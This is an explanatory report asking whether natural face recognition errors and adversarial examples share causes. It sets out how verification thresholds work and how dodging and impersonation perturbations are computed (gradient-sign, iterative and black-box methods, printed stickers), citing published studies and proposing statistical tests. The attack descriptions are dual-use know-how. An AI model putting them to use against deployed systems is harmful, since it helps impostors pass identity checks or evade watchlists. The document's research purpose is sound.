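# Do the natural errors of face recognition systems share causes with adversarial examples?

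## How face recognition makes decisions and how it fails

Face recognition systems use photographs to determine whether two faces belong to the same person. Phones, airports, banks and police forces rely on these systems. They sometimes make errors on ordinary photographs, and people can also cause errors by adding small, computed changes to an image. Do the two kinds of error share causes?

Face recognition algorithms can mistake one person for another even when nobody has altered the photographs. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) ran four commercial algorithms on photographs of about 2,000 people, all facing the camera in even light with neutral expressions. Every algorithm scored some pairs of different people high enough to count as a match, even though the researchers had excluded comparisons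 between twins. When 801 untrained volunteers looked at a selection of these pairs, they judged 8.5% of those that passed only the loosest match threshold to show the same person, and 21% of those that passed a much stricter one.

In *AdvFaces*, Deb, Zhang and Jain (2019) engineered a recognition error. They trained a neural network to compute faint noise for face photographs and added such noise to a picture of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. The altered picture still looks like Ronaldo, but ArcFace, a widely used open-source recognition model, matched it to a stored photograph of the actor Brad Pitt.

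Some natural false matches lack any resemblance that people can see, as the altered photograph does, although the pairs in the commercial test had one. Rathgeb, Fischer and colleagues (2022) warn in *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations* that a recognition system may also give high scores to faces that look quite different. Patrick Grother, who works on face recognition at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows in his slides *Face Recognition* (2026) that comparisons with a tiny image of 32 by 24 pixels also yield high scores for the wrong person.

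### From photograph to decision

A face recognition system usually starts with a detector that locates the face and five landmarks on it, as Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) describe in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*. Software then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until the landmarks sit at standard positions, and crops it around the face. The recognition network often receives only 112 by 112 pixels. Alignment matters a good deal. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, cite a result in which it raised the FaceNet model's accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of the errors.

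The network turns the aligned crop into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 of them in the version of ArcFace that Rathgeb and colleagues used). Training adjusts the network so that embeddings are close together for images of the same person and far apart for images of different people. An ordinary image classifier instead picks one name from a fixed list, so it is of little use at a border, where most travellers never appeared in the training data. This report focuses on systems that must handle such newcomers, which Tong, Chen and colleagues call "open-set" in *FaceSec*.

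To compare two photographs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the system takes their embeddings $f(x_1)$ and $f(x_2)$ and computes a similarity score, usually the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x_1,x_2)=\frac{f(x_1)\cdot f(x_2)}{\|f(x_1)\|\,\|f(x_2)\|}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and an image compared with itself scores 1. If the score reaches a threshold $\tau$, the system declares a match. Some researchers use the squared distance between embeddings instead, which is equivalent because it equals $2-2s$ for embeddings of length 1. *RobFR* (2020), Yang, Yang and colleagues' benchmark of attacks on face recognition, uses a squared distance of 1.432 as the threshold for ArcFace. That equals a cosine of 0.284, very close to the 0.28 that Deb and colleagues used.

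Two photographs of the same person form a mated pair, and photographs of two different people form a non-mated pair. The system can therefore go wrong in two ways, and each has its own rate:

- The false match rate, FMR, is the share of non-mated pairs that score at or above the threshold.
- The false non-match rate, FNMR, is the share of mated pairs that score below it.

Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. Grother describes the threshold as a setting the system's owner chooses to carry out a policy, and no single value is correct for every system. A phone company may want a high threshold so that strangers can rarely unlock a phone, while the operator of a photo album may accept occasional mismatches.

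An FMR also depends on which non-mated pairs are used to measure it. Rathgeb and colleagues set a commercial system to an FMR of 0.1%, measured on non-mated pairs not chosen for resemblance. They then tested it on lookalike pairs from the web, none of them digitally altered for the test, and the system matched 29.8% of them. At a stricter FMR of 0.01%, it still matched 17.2%, while its FNMR stayed under 0.2%. An FMR of 0.1% is therefore an average over mostly easy comparisons, with the errors concentrated in a small share of pairs. This leaves the question of why those pairs fail when nearly all others do not.

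The right threshold also depends on how the image is prepared. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that researchers had copied one set of thresholds from paper to paper since 2021. These thresholds gave an FMR near the intended 1% on aligned crops, but between 2.3% and 5.4% when the network received the whole photograph, squeezed to size. Image preparation can therefore determine whether a system misjudges a given pair of pictures.

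### One comparison or millions

Everything so far concerns verification, or one-to-one comparison, such as checking whether a traveller matches a passport photograph. Identification, or one-to-many search, looks for an unknown person from a picture in a gallery of stored images. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of human accuracy on low-resolution faces, describes both as parts of police work.

A search gives many chances for error. If the system compares the picture with each of $N$ people in turn, and the person is not in the gallery, then it avoids a false match only if all $N$ comparisons stay below the threshold. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the resulting false positive identification rate (FPIR), the chance that a search returns at least one wrong person:

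$$\text{FPIR}=1-(1-\text{FMR})^N\approx N\cdot\text{FMR}$$

The approximation holds while the product is small. At an FMR of one in a million, which would be strict for a passport gate, about 0.1% of searches give a false match with 1,000 people in the gallery, nearly 10% with 100,000, and 63% with a million. To keep that percentage fixed as the gallery grows, the owner has to raise the threshold.

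The formula treats all non-mated pairs as interchangeable, but the lookalike test shows that they are not. A larger gallery is more likely to contain somebody who resembles the person in the picture. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews measurements showing that non-mated scores rise as the gallery grows, while mated scores stay about the same. The formula also does not describe every algorithm. According to NIST, a significant minority of search algorithms do not work as $N$ separate comparisons, and some of them hold the false positive rate constant as the gallery grows.

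Investigators often set no threshold and ask for the few highest-scoring candidates, however low their scores. Such a search returns candidates even if the right person isn't in the database. A human reviewer then decides whether any of them is a match, and the process has sometimes ended in a wrongful arrest.

### Computing an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually too slightly for people to notice, to make a model give a wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues first demonstrated the effect on neural networks in 2013, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020).

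For a pair of faces the definition runs as follows. Let $x$ be the photograph that the attacker can change, $x_r$ the reference photograph, and $C(x,x_r)$ the system's decision, 1 for a match and 0 for a non-match. The adversarial distance is the size of the smallest change $\delta$ that reverses the decision:

$$\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|_p\quad\text{such that}\quad C(x+\delta,x_r)\neq C(x,x_r)$$

The altered image must also remain a valid image. The subscript $p$ indicates the measure of size. With $p=\infty$, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value, and with $p=2$ it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In practice, researchers find an upper limit on the distance by varying the size of the change an attack may make until they have narrowed down the point where the attack begins to work.

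The formula above requires a reversed decision, whether the original one was right or wrong. The attack success rate in Yang and colleagues' benchmark instead counts every pair on which the final decision is wrong, so a pair that the system already misjudged would count as a success even if nothing were changed. This is reasonable for measuring security, but it would not work for testing whether natural errors and adversarial weakness go together, because the two would overlap by definition.

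Attackers have two goals, dodging and impersonation. Dodging lowers the score of a mated pair until the system misses the match, for example to escape a watchlist. This is a false non-match. Impersonation raises the score of a non-mated pair until the system accepts one person as another, which is a false match. The same two errors occur naturally.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 for image classifiers. It uses the gradient, a list that gives for every pixel value how much a small increase would raise or lower some quantity. For a classifier this quantity is the training loss $J$, which measures how badly the model does on the correct label $y$:

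$$x_{adv}=x+\epsilon\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

Every pixel value moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever makes the loss larger. A face recognition system in use has no list of labels, so the attacker puts the similarity score in place of the loss. To dodge, the attacker moves every pixel value in the direction that lowers the score:

$$x_{adv}=x-\epsilon\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_x s(x,x_r))$$

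An impersonation attack changes the minus to a plus and uses a photograph of the victim as $x_r$. In a dodging attack, it helps to use a second photograph of the attacker as $x_r$, because an image compared with itself has the highest possible score, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for changing the image.

Such tiny steps matter because their effects add up across the image. A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels holds 37,632 values. Changing one value barely shifts the score, but the attack sets the sign of every step so that all the shifts are in the same direction. Random noise of the same size isn't coordinated in this way, so its effects largely cancel.

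The basic iterative method repeats the step with a smaller stride $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1}=\text{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t-\alpha\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_x s(x_t,x_r))\big)$$

The clip operation keeps every pixel value within $\epsilon$ of the original. Recomputing the gradient helps because it describes the network only near the current image. *AdvBiom* (Deb, Mistry and Parthe, 2023) shows the difference on a photograph of the golfer Tiger Woods, with ArcFace as the model and a threshold of 0.36. One step lowered the score between the original and the altered image to 0.27, already a non-match. Projected gradient descent, a close relative of the iterative method, lowered it to 0.12, but its noise was easier to see.

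Much smaller changes are often enough. On the 0 to 255 pixel scale, Yang and colleagues found that the iterative method needed a median change of only 1.5 levels for dodging and 1.2 for impersonation against ArcFace. No median exceeded 1.8 for any of the 15 ordinary models in their benchmark. The same approach works for objects that a person can wear. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) applies it to a printed sticker, lowering the cosine for dodging and raising it for impersonation. The sticker is plainly visible, so it is not an imperceptible change in the strict sense.

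All these calculations need the gradient, so the attacker must have access to the network's inner workings. This is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and must either send the system many trial images or compute the noise on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also causes an error in the target. Transfer makes commercial services vulnerable even though their networks are secret. When Yang and colleagues had white-box access, impersonation needed a smaller median change than dodging on 14 of their 15 models, but they found impersonation harder when they lacked access. Deb and colleagues also found impersonation harder with AdvFaces, whose noise succeeded against ArcFace in 64.5% of dodging attempts and 24.3% of impersonation attempts.

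Published attack success rates call for some caution because many experiments skip the alignment step. Parlayıcı and colleagues passed images altered by a standard transfer attack through a realistic sequence of detection, alignment and cropping, and dodging success fell from 54.8% to 24.3%. The drop came from resampling, which blurred a pattern tuned to a different pixel grid. Cropping removed little of the noise. An attack that accounted for alignment from the start recovered most of the loss. Comparisons of a system's natural and adversarial errors should therefore use the same pipeline for both.

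### Three versions of the question

Among Yang and colleagues' 15 models, which all scored between 98.2% and 99.7% on a standard test, greater accuracy did not bring substantially greater robustness to attack. This result compares whole models within a narrow range of accuracy, so it doesn't show which inputs fail or why. Natural errors and adversarial examples could have "the same causes" in at least three senses, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

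The most direct hypothesis is that the same images are prone to both kinds of failure. If so, photographs that cause natural errors, or nearly cause them, should also need smaller adversarial changes to flip the decision. But the score margin, the gap between score and threshold, could account for the whole connection. When a pair's score lies just above the threshold, either poor lighting or computed noise can easily push it below. A statistical test therefore has to allow for the margin.

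A second version is about people. Someone's face may lie close to many others in embedding space, so that strangers match it by accident and impersonators can match it with little effort. This could be true across a person's photographs even if no single photograph stood out. It could also be false while the version about images is true. For example, a blurred picture of an otherwise easily recognised person may be both error-prone and easy to attack, but we couldn't infer from it that the person's other pictures are too.

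In the deepest version of a shared cause, natural errors and adversarial examples both arise from the features the network has learned, which are the patterns in an image that it responds to. Suppose a network relies heavily on the fine texture of eyebrows. Two strangers with similar eyebrows might then match by accident, and an attacker might produce a match by adding noise that imitates the texture. These errors would share a cause even if they involved different photographs of different people, so lists of failed images could not settle the question. A researcher would have to change what the network has learned, for instance by retraining it to ignore the texture, and see whether both kinds of error became rarer.

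## How to test whether the two kinds of failure are related

The most obvious test of whether the same images are prone to both kinds of failure is to measure the adversarial distance of every photograph pair in two sets and compare the sets. One is a small set of pairs that a face recognition system judged wrongly, and the other is a much larger set that it judged correctly.

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for classifiers of small pictures, such as handwritten digits and items of clothing. They estimated the distances with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. Misclassified images needed significantly smaller changes on average than correctly classified ones, even after adversarial training, which mixes attacked images into the training data.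 The researchers suspect that training itself causes this difference, because it penalises mistakes and so keeps moving the boundary between two answers towards the images that the network still gets wrong.

Face recognition needs a more careful comparison because each error involves a pair of photographs, and the two types of error, false matches and false non-matches, need not occur together. In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) used the same form of test to ask whether photographs that a gender classifier gets wrong also cause recognition errors. They sorted pairs of mugshot-style photographs of different people by whether the classifier had misjudged neither, one or both, and compared their similarity scores. Pairs with one misjudged photograph scored lower than average, which makes false matches less likely. Pairs with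 two scored higher, but they were rare (about 96,000 against 24.6 million among African-American men, with a Microsoft classifier). People with a mixture of right and wrong gender classifications had more false non-matches than people whose photographs the classifier always got right. A single list of "bad images" would have hidden these differences, so a test of adversarial weakness should also treat false matches and false non-matches separately.

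### The score margin

Even a large difference in adversarial distance may have a dull explanation. Over a small change $\delta$, the score moves by about $\nabla_x s\cdot\delta$. The most effective change of size $\epsilon$ moves it by $\epsilon\|\nabla_x s\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. The decision flips once this movement equals the score margin, which gives

$$\text{adversarial distance}\approx\frac{|\tau-s(x,x_r)|}{\|\nabla_x s(x,x_r)\|_q}$$

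The distance is roughly the margin divided by the local slope of the score. When $p=\infty$, the slope is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and when $p=2$, it is the gradient's Euclidean length. The formula is approximate because the slope changes as the input changes, so DeepFool applies a version of it repeatedly.

An example with invented numbers shows this problem. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and two non-mated pairs score 0.28 and 0.05. Both have the same slope, and their scores vary between sets of photographs of the same people, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. The margins are 0.02 and 0.25, so the low-scoring pair needs 12.5 times as much change to cross the threshold. The high-scoring pair is also far more likely to fail by chance. Its score is only 0.4 standard deviations below the threshold, so new photographs would carry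 it over about 34% of the time. The low-scoring pair is 5 standard deviations below, and its chance is about 3 in 10 million. Many such pairs would show a strong correlation between natural errors and ease of attack, even though this imaginary network has no flaw that could link them.

The margin also distorts the comparison between errors and correct decisions. If non-mated scores followed a normal curve and the threshold gave an FMR of one in a million, the average correctly rejected pair would lie about 4.75 standard deviations below the threshold, and the average false match only 0.2 above it. With equal slopes, false matches would be about 24 times easier to reverse, just because very high scores are rare. The result of Mickisch and colleagues is open to a similar objection. They report that their networks usually gave high confidence to both right and wrong answers, so the margin may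 not fully explain their result, but they did not compare images of equal confidence.

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) measured how much the margin explains in practice for image classifiers trained to resist attacks. For 10,000 test images, they compared adversarial distance with the gap between the network's two highest outputs, which is a classifier's counterpart of the score margin. The two were strongly correlated in most models (up to 0.86), and the researchers could identify the easily attacked images from the outputs alone. Two models had weaker correlations, which shows that the slope can also vary enough between images to matter.

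Face recognition shows signs of the same effect. In *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020) computed the noise that attackers needed to pass as celebrities in the VGG-Face model. In one comparison, pale-skinned male attackers generally needed less noise to impersonate other pale-skinned men than women or people with darker skin. People who share sex, age and skin colour tend to have higher similarity scores before anyone adds noise, so a smaller margin could explain much of this difference, and it would also make accidental matches between them more common.

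A researcher needs to know whether the slope predicts natural errors among pairs with the same margin. Suppose two more non-mated pairs both score 0.20, but one has twice the slope of the other and therefore needs half the change. If the steeper score also responds twice as strongly to ordinary differences in lighting and pose, its standard deviation is 0.10 instead of 0.05, and its chance of a false match is 16% instead of 2.3%. The two kinds of failure would then share a weakness. If the score is steep only for changes that never occur in ordinary photographs, the standard deviation would stay at 0.05 and both pairs would have a 2.3% chance of failing. The attacker would then be exploiting something that plays no part in natural errors.

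A regression can separate these cases:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{error})}{1-P(\text{error})}=\beta_0+\beta_1\cdot\text{margin}+\beta_2\cdot\log(\text{slope})$$

A positive $\beta_2$ means that steeper pairs fail more often at the same margin. However, the score of a pair of photographs and the threshold fully determine whether that pair fails, so knowing the slope as well cannot improve the prediction. The researcher should therefore measure the margin and slope on one set of photographs and count the errors on other photographs of the same people.

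Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, came close to this test with image classifiers. Their approach was to compare images that had received the same answer with the same confidence:

1. They adjusted each classifier's confidence on a separate set of images so that it matched the actual error rate there. Of the answers given with 80% confidence, for example, about 20% should be wrong.
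2. They measured how large a change each image needed before the classifier altered its answer.
3. They fitted a curve for the typical change at each level of confidence and looked for images that needed much less than the curve predicted.
4. They checked the 50 most extreme images and divided the number of errors by the number that the classifier's confidence implied.

With a classifier of cats and dogs, the first 20 images selected contained four times as many errors as expected, and all 50 contained more than twice as many. Random selection found errors at almost exactly the expected rate. The method also did best on a classifier that labelled face photographs as male or female, although random selection found nearly twice the expected number of errors there. This is good evidence that ease of attack can reveal errors that confidence does not. But the researchers had deliberately created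 the weaknesses, for example by removing black cats from the training images or turning the test faces grey, and none of the classifiers had to decide whether two faces belonged to the same person.

### Correcting and detecting errors

Another approach is to try to correct natural errors with imperceptible changes, as *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) proposes for misclassified face photographs. For a classifier with many possible answers, correcting an error is a separate test from changing the answer, because a small change may replace one wrong answer with another. Verification has only two answers, so any change that reverses a wrong answer also corrects it. Correcting a false match means lowering the similarity score between two different people, using the same calculation that an attacker uses for dodging.

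The experiment needs a control group of correct decisions with the same margins as the errors. Tiny changes are enough to fool ordinary face recognition models, so they will probably undo many errors as well. If the errors are no easier to reverse than these correct decisions, a high success rate only confirms that the network is sensitive to small changes in general.

Researchers can also build one detector for both kinds of failure. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) describes a method that transforms an image and measures how much the classifier's output probabilities shift, assuming that wrong answers are less stable than right ones. If such a detector catches both natural errors and attacks, both are unstable under these transformations, but they may still have different causes, since any input close to a decision boundary is likely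 to be unstable.

### Errors that models share

Adversarial noise computed on one network often fools another. If natural errors come from the same learned features that the noise exploits, they should also recur across networks. A researcher can test this by running two systems on the same pairs of face images and counting the errors they share.

The raw count is misleading, because two accurate systems agree on nearly everything. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a statistic they call error consistency. If the systems are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong in a share $c_{exp}$ of cases:

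$$c_{exp}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency compares the observed share $c_{obs}$ with this figure:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

A $\kappa$ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and 1 means that the systems fail on exactly the same cases. Suppose two systems each misjudge 100 of 100,000 pairs and have 40 of these errors in common. They agree on 99.88% of pairs, while unrelated systems with the same error rates would agree on 99.80%, so $\kappa$ is 0.40. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret $\kappa$ for two equally accurate systems as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement.

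The statistic $\kappa$ is hard to interpret when the systems differ in accuracy, because a system that makes many more errors than the other cannot have all of them in common with it. In face recognition, a researcher can avoid this by setting both thresholds to give the same false match rate (FMR). Rare errors are a bigger problem. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 test cases, the 95% confidence interval for $\kappa$ is about 0.2 wide. For systems that are almost always right, small samples also give values that are too low, because $\kappa$ is zero whenever one of the systems happens to make no errors. At the strict thresholds of real face recognition, 400 randomly chosen non-mated pairs would usually produce no false matches.

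Two networks can have a high $\kappa$ without sharing a mechanism. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two sorting algorithms can always produce the same output by different methods, and they treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a shared strategy. Two face recognition networks might both fail on a pair of photographs because the people are twins, one photograph is badly blurred, or one is mislabelled. Comparing the networks with people helps to rule out such causes. When Geirhos and colleagues showed altered pictures of objects to 16 networks and to human volunteers, the networks agreed with one another even more than the volunteers did about which pictures were hard. In two of the three experiments, agreement between networks and people was close to zero, so pictures that are hard for everyone cannot explain why the networks agreed with one another.

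If shared features cause both natural errors and adversarial failures, two networks that make many of the same natural errors should also be vulnerable to the same adversarial images. A researcher could compute $\kappa$ for many pairs of networks and check whether it rises with the rate at which attacks transfer between them. Transfer rates vary enough to make this worthwhile. Li and colleagues, for example, found that their impersonation images did not transfer well to other networks. This comparison should also account for the margin, because a pair of images that scores just below the threshold in both networks can fail in both without shared features being the cause.

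### Whether people see a resemblance

An adversarial image of one person doesn't look to people like the other person the system matches it to. If falsely matched strangers don't look alike to people either, the two failures have something in common. Researchers can test this by showing human reviewers pairs of images that the system falsely matched and asking whether each pair shows one person or two. The choice of system matters because Edakoth and colleagues found that reviewers accepted false matches from some algorithms more often than those from others.

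Neither answer settles the cause. Two people may look different and still match because of blur, an extreme pose or a detector that cropped the wrong part of the picture. A network may also match real lookalikes because of a fine skin texture that the reviewers didn't notice. People also make mistakes when they judge unfamiliar faces. A fair experiment would show reviewers the same small crop that the network receives and mix in correctly rejected pairs with scores just below the threshold. If reviewers find those pairs just as similar as the false matches, resemblance doesn't explain why the network matched some pairs and not others.

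### Retraining the network

These tests all measure associations in a trained network, whereas retraining changes the suspected cause. A researcher could train two copies of a network on the same photographs, adding adversarial examples for only one, and compare their natural errors. The reverse experiment is to add difficult natural photographs, such as lookalikes or blurred faces, to the training data and test whether the network becomes harder to attack.

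Retraining usually shifts similarity scores, so the researcher has to set a new threshold for each copy before comparing them. Otherwise a fall in false matches could just reflect lower scores overall, which would also raise false non-matches. A third copy, trained with random noise of the same strength, would show whether any benefit comes from the adversarial examples or from more varied training images.

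Improvement in both directions would be strong evidence for a common cause. A failure to improve would be harder to interpret, because adversarial training may remove both fragile features that cause errors and fragile features that help the network tell people apart, and the two effects could cancel out. A larger average adversarial distance does not guarantee fewer errors either. In experiments by Mickisch and colleagues, adversarial training kept the decision boundary farther from images in general, but the boundary still moved closer to misclassified images during training.

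### How careless measurement creates or hides a link

Poor image preparation and copied thresholds can also distort the comparison. In November 2026, Parlayıcı and colleagues examined thirteen methods, published since 2021, that use dodging to protect privacy. These methods alter a person's own photographs so that face recognition fails to match them. The study found that only one method's evaluation detected and aligned faces as deployed systems do, and that ten relied on the copied thresholds, which are too low for whole photographs.

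Such thresholds could produce a false correlation between natural and adversarial errors. For the MobileFace model, the inherited threshold was 0.302, but whole photographs needed a threshold of 0.402 to keep the FMR at 1%. A threshold that is too low accepts more strangers and also makes impersonation easier, because the attacker doesn't have to raise the score as much. In a comparison of several models, the ones with more false matches might well be easier to impersonate only because their thresholds were further off. Dodging would look harder than it is, since the attacker has to lower the score further. When the researchers reran two published impersonation methods with corrected thresholds, the success rates fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%.

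Incorrect image preparation affects the attack itself. In one test, shifting the grid on which software samples the photograph by half an output pixel, with nothing else changed, cut the dodging success of a standard attack on one model from 66% to 10.5%. Success that depends on such a small shift reveals little about how the network represents faces. Incorrect preparation can also make an attack look weaker than it is. The one method whose developers had aligned the faces succeeded 17.8% of the time on whole photographs and 42.9% on aligned crops.

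Tests on two commercial services suggest that evaluations on aligned crops are more reliable than evaluations on whole photographs. The standard attack had a success rate of 72.0% when evaluated on whole photographs and 13.0% on aligned crops. Its actual success rate was 13.1% on Face++ and 8.0% on Amazon's Rekognition.

Parlayıcı and colleagues recommend measuring how far an attack moves the similarity score, not just how often it succeeds. Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so they hide differences among very weak or very strong attacks. As the researchers raised the limit on the noise from 8 to 32 pixel levels, the gap in success rate between the two ways of preparing images varied by a factor of 8.2, while the gap in score varied by a factor of only 1.34. A wrong threshold also can't distort the change in score, so it is a better measure to compare with natural errors.

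### An ideal study of a deployed system

The best evidence would come from errors made by a system in real use. Its operator would have to keep the original photographs, the scores, the threshold and the software version so that researchers could reproduce each decision. The researchers would also need independent confirmation of who the people were. This confirmation is harder to get for false matches than for false non-matches, because a traveller whom a gate wrongly turns away will usually go to a member of staff, but nobody complains when the gate accepts an impostor. A collection of reported errors would therefore miss many false matches, and those might differ from the reported ones.

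The researchers would match each error with correct decisions from the same camera and period, involving people of similar age, sex and skin colour and photographs of similar quality. They would then measure the margins and slopes using photographs of the same people taken on other occasions. If two strangers whom the system later confused had scored 0.20 on older photographs, the researchers would compare them with pairs of strangers who had the same score on older photographs but whom the system never confused.

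Measuring the slope directly requires access to the network. If the operator refuses, the researchers could train a substitute. Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021) did this for classifiers of numerical data in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*. They sent a closed model many inputs, trained a substitute to reproduce its confidence, and used the substitute's slope to find changes that altered the original model's answers. They assumed an unlimited number of queries, which few operators would allow. For face recognition, the researchers would also want to check that the substitute reproduces both the system's natural errors and its typical scores, because otherwise the substitute's slopes would be weak evidence about the system that failed.

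Researchers can also estimate the adversarial distance from a system's yes-or-no answers alone. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, begin an impersonation with the victim's own photograph, which the system accepts. They move it gradually towards the attacker's photograph and keep a step only if the system still accepts the result. This gives an upper limit on the adversarial distance, but a loose one unless the number of queries is large. When they tested an older method for dodging ArcFace, the measured distortion shrank about a thousandfold between 1,000 and 100,000 queries. Researchers would have to use the same number of queries for every pair of photographs, or the pairs with fewer queries would look more robust than they are.

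At an FMR of one in a million, the study would need about 100 million non-mated comparisons to produce 100 false matches. Taking one photograph each of about 14,000 people and comparing every pair would supply that many. The false matches would be errors by the deployed network on real photographs, but most would not have occurred in service, because a gate compares each traveller with one passport and nearly all travellers carry their own.

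The 100 million comparisons would not be independent, because each photograph appears in about 14,000 of them, and one person with an unusually confusable face could account for a large share of the false matches. In *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) simulated two equally accurate algorithms on 50 people with five photographs each. Three of the six confidence-interval methods they tried could have led a researcher to conclude that one algorithm was worse. For rare errors they recommend Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions close to zero, with an adjustment for repeated photographs. The regression on margin and slope needs a similar adjustment for people who appear more than once, because otherwise a chance association driven by a handful of faces could look like a property of the whole system.

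## Theories of a common cause and of separate causes

The strongest theoretical case for a common cause is based on errors on images with random noise. Suppose a classifier gets a photograph right but misclassifies 1% of copies with random noise added to every pixel. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that we should then also expect an error very close to the original photograph, where an attack can find it.

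The argument also applies to face verification. For any reference photograph, the threshold divides all possible images into matches and non-matches, so the system is a binary classifier.

### Errors in noise and errors nearby

Let $x$ be an image that the system judges correctly, and suppose that the boundary between match and non-match is flat, at a distance $d$ from $x$. Let $w$ be the direction of length 1 that leads straight to the boundary. The noise $z$ changes each of the $n$ pixel values by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of the noise along $w$, which is $w\cdot z$, brings the image closer to the boundary. This is a sum of independent normal variables, and its variance is

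$$\sigma^2(w_1^2+\dots+w_n^2)=\sigma^2$$

Its standard deviation is therefore $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. A noisy copy is an error if $w\cdot z$ exceeds $d$, which happens with probability

$$\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The minus sign makes the distance positive, because $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative for error rates below one half.

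A 112 by 112 colour crop has 37,632 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma=0.1$ causes 1% errors, the boundary is 0.23 away, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33. A typical noise vector changes each of the 37,632 values separately, so its length is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}=0.1\times194=19.4$, or 83 times the distance to the boundary. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, the noise has a standard deviation of about 25 levels per value, while an attacker who knows the direction $w$ needs a change of only about 0.3 levels per value.

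Making errors in noise rarer protects surprisingly little against an attacker. When the error rate falls by a factor of 10,000, to one in a million, the distance the attacker must cover only doubles, to 0.48.

Real boundaries are curved, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (tiny images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs of many kinds of object). For each test image, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors and searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. Most images lay close to the predicted line. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and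 the search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found a different error at only 0.024.

A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers boundaries of every shape. Among all sets of errors that contain the same share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, a set with a flat boundary stays farthest from the typical noisy copy. If $E$ is the set of errors, then for any distance $\epsilon$,

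$$P\big(\text{dist}(x+z,E)\le\epsilon\big)\ \ge\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\epsilon/\sigma\big)$$

The right-hand side equals one half when $\epsilon=-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, so for any network, at least half of the noisy copies are within that distance of an error.

The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean photograph. Suppose a classifier erred only on images more than 19.56 away from the clean crop in the example above. About 1% of the noisy copies would be errors, and the typical noisy copy would be only 0.16 from an error, but the clean crop would be extremely hard to attack. The theorem allows such a classifier, but the measurements show that ordinary networks don't behave like this. Ford and colleagues also found an exception, an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits. It resisted small changes better than an ordinary network but was less accurate in noise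 (78.2% against 96.9%).

### Noise is not another photograph

The argument links adversarial examples to errors under random noise, but natural errors in face recognition usually have a different origin. A false match occurs without anyone adding anything to either photograph. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that the scores of non-mated pairs have a standard deviation of about 0.11 on four standard models. False matches come from the upper end of this spread, which depends on how faces differ and how the network represents them. Adding noise to one photograph shows only how the score of a single pair varies.

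Differences between real photographs also follow patterns. When a head turns or the light changes, thousands of pixel values change together. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated that natural images of one kind, such as bedrooms, vary substantially in only about 20 directions, although each image had 150,528 pixel values.

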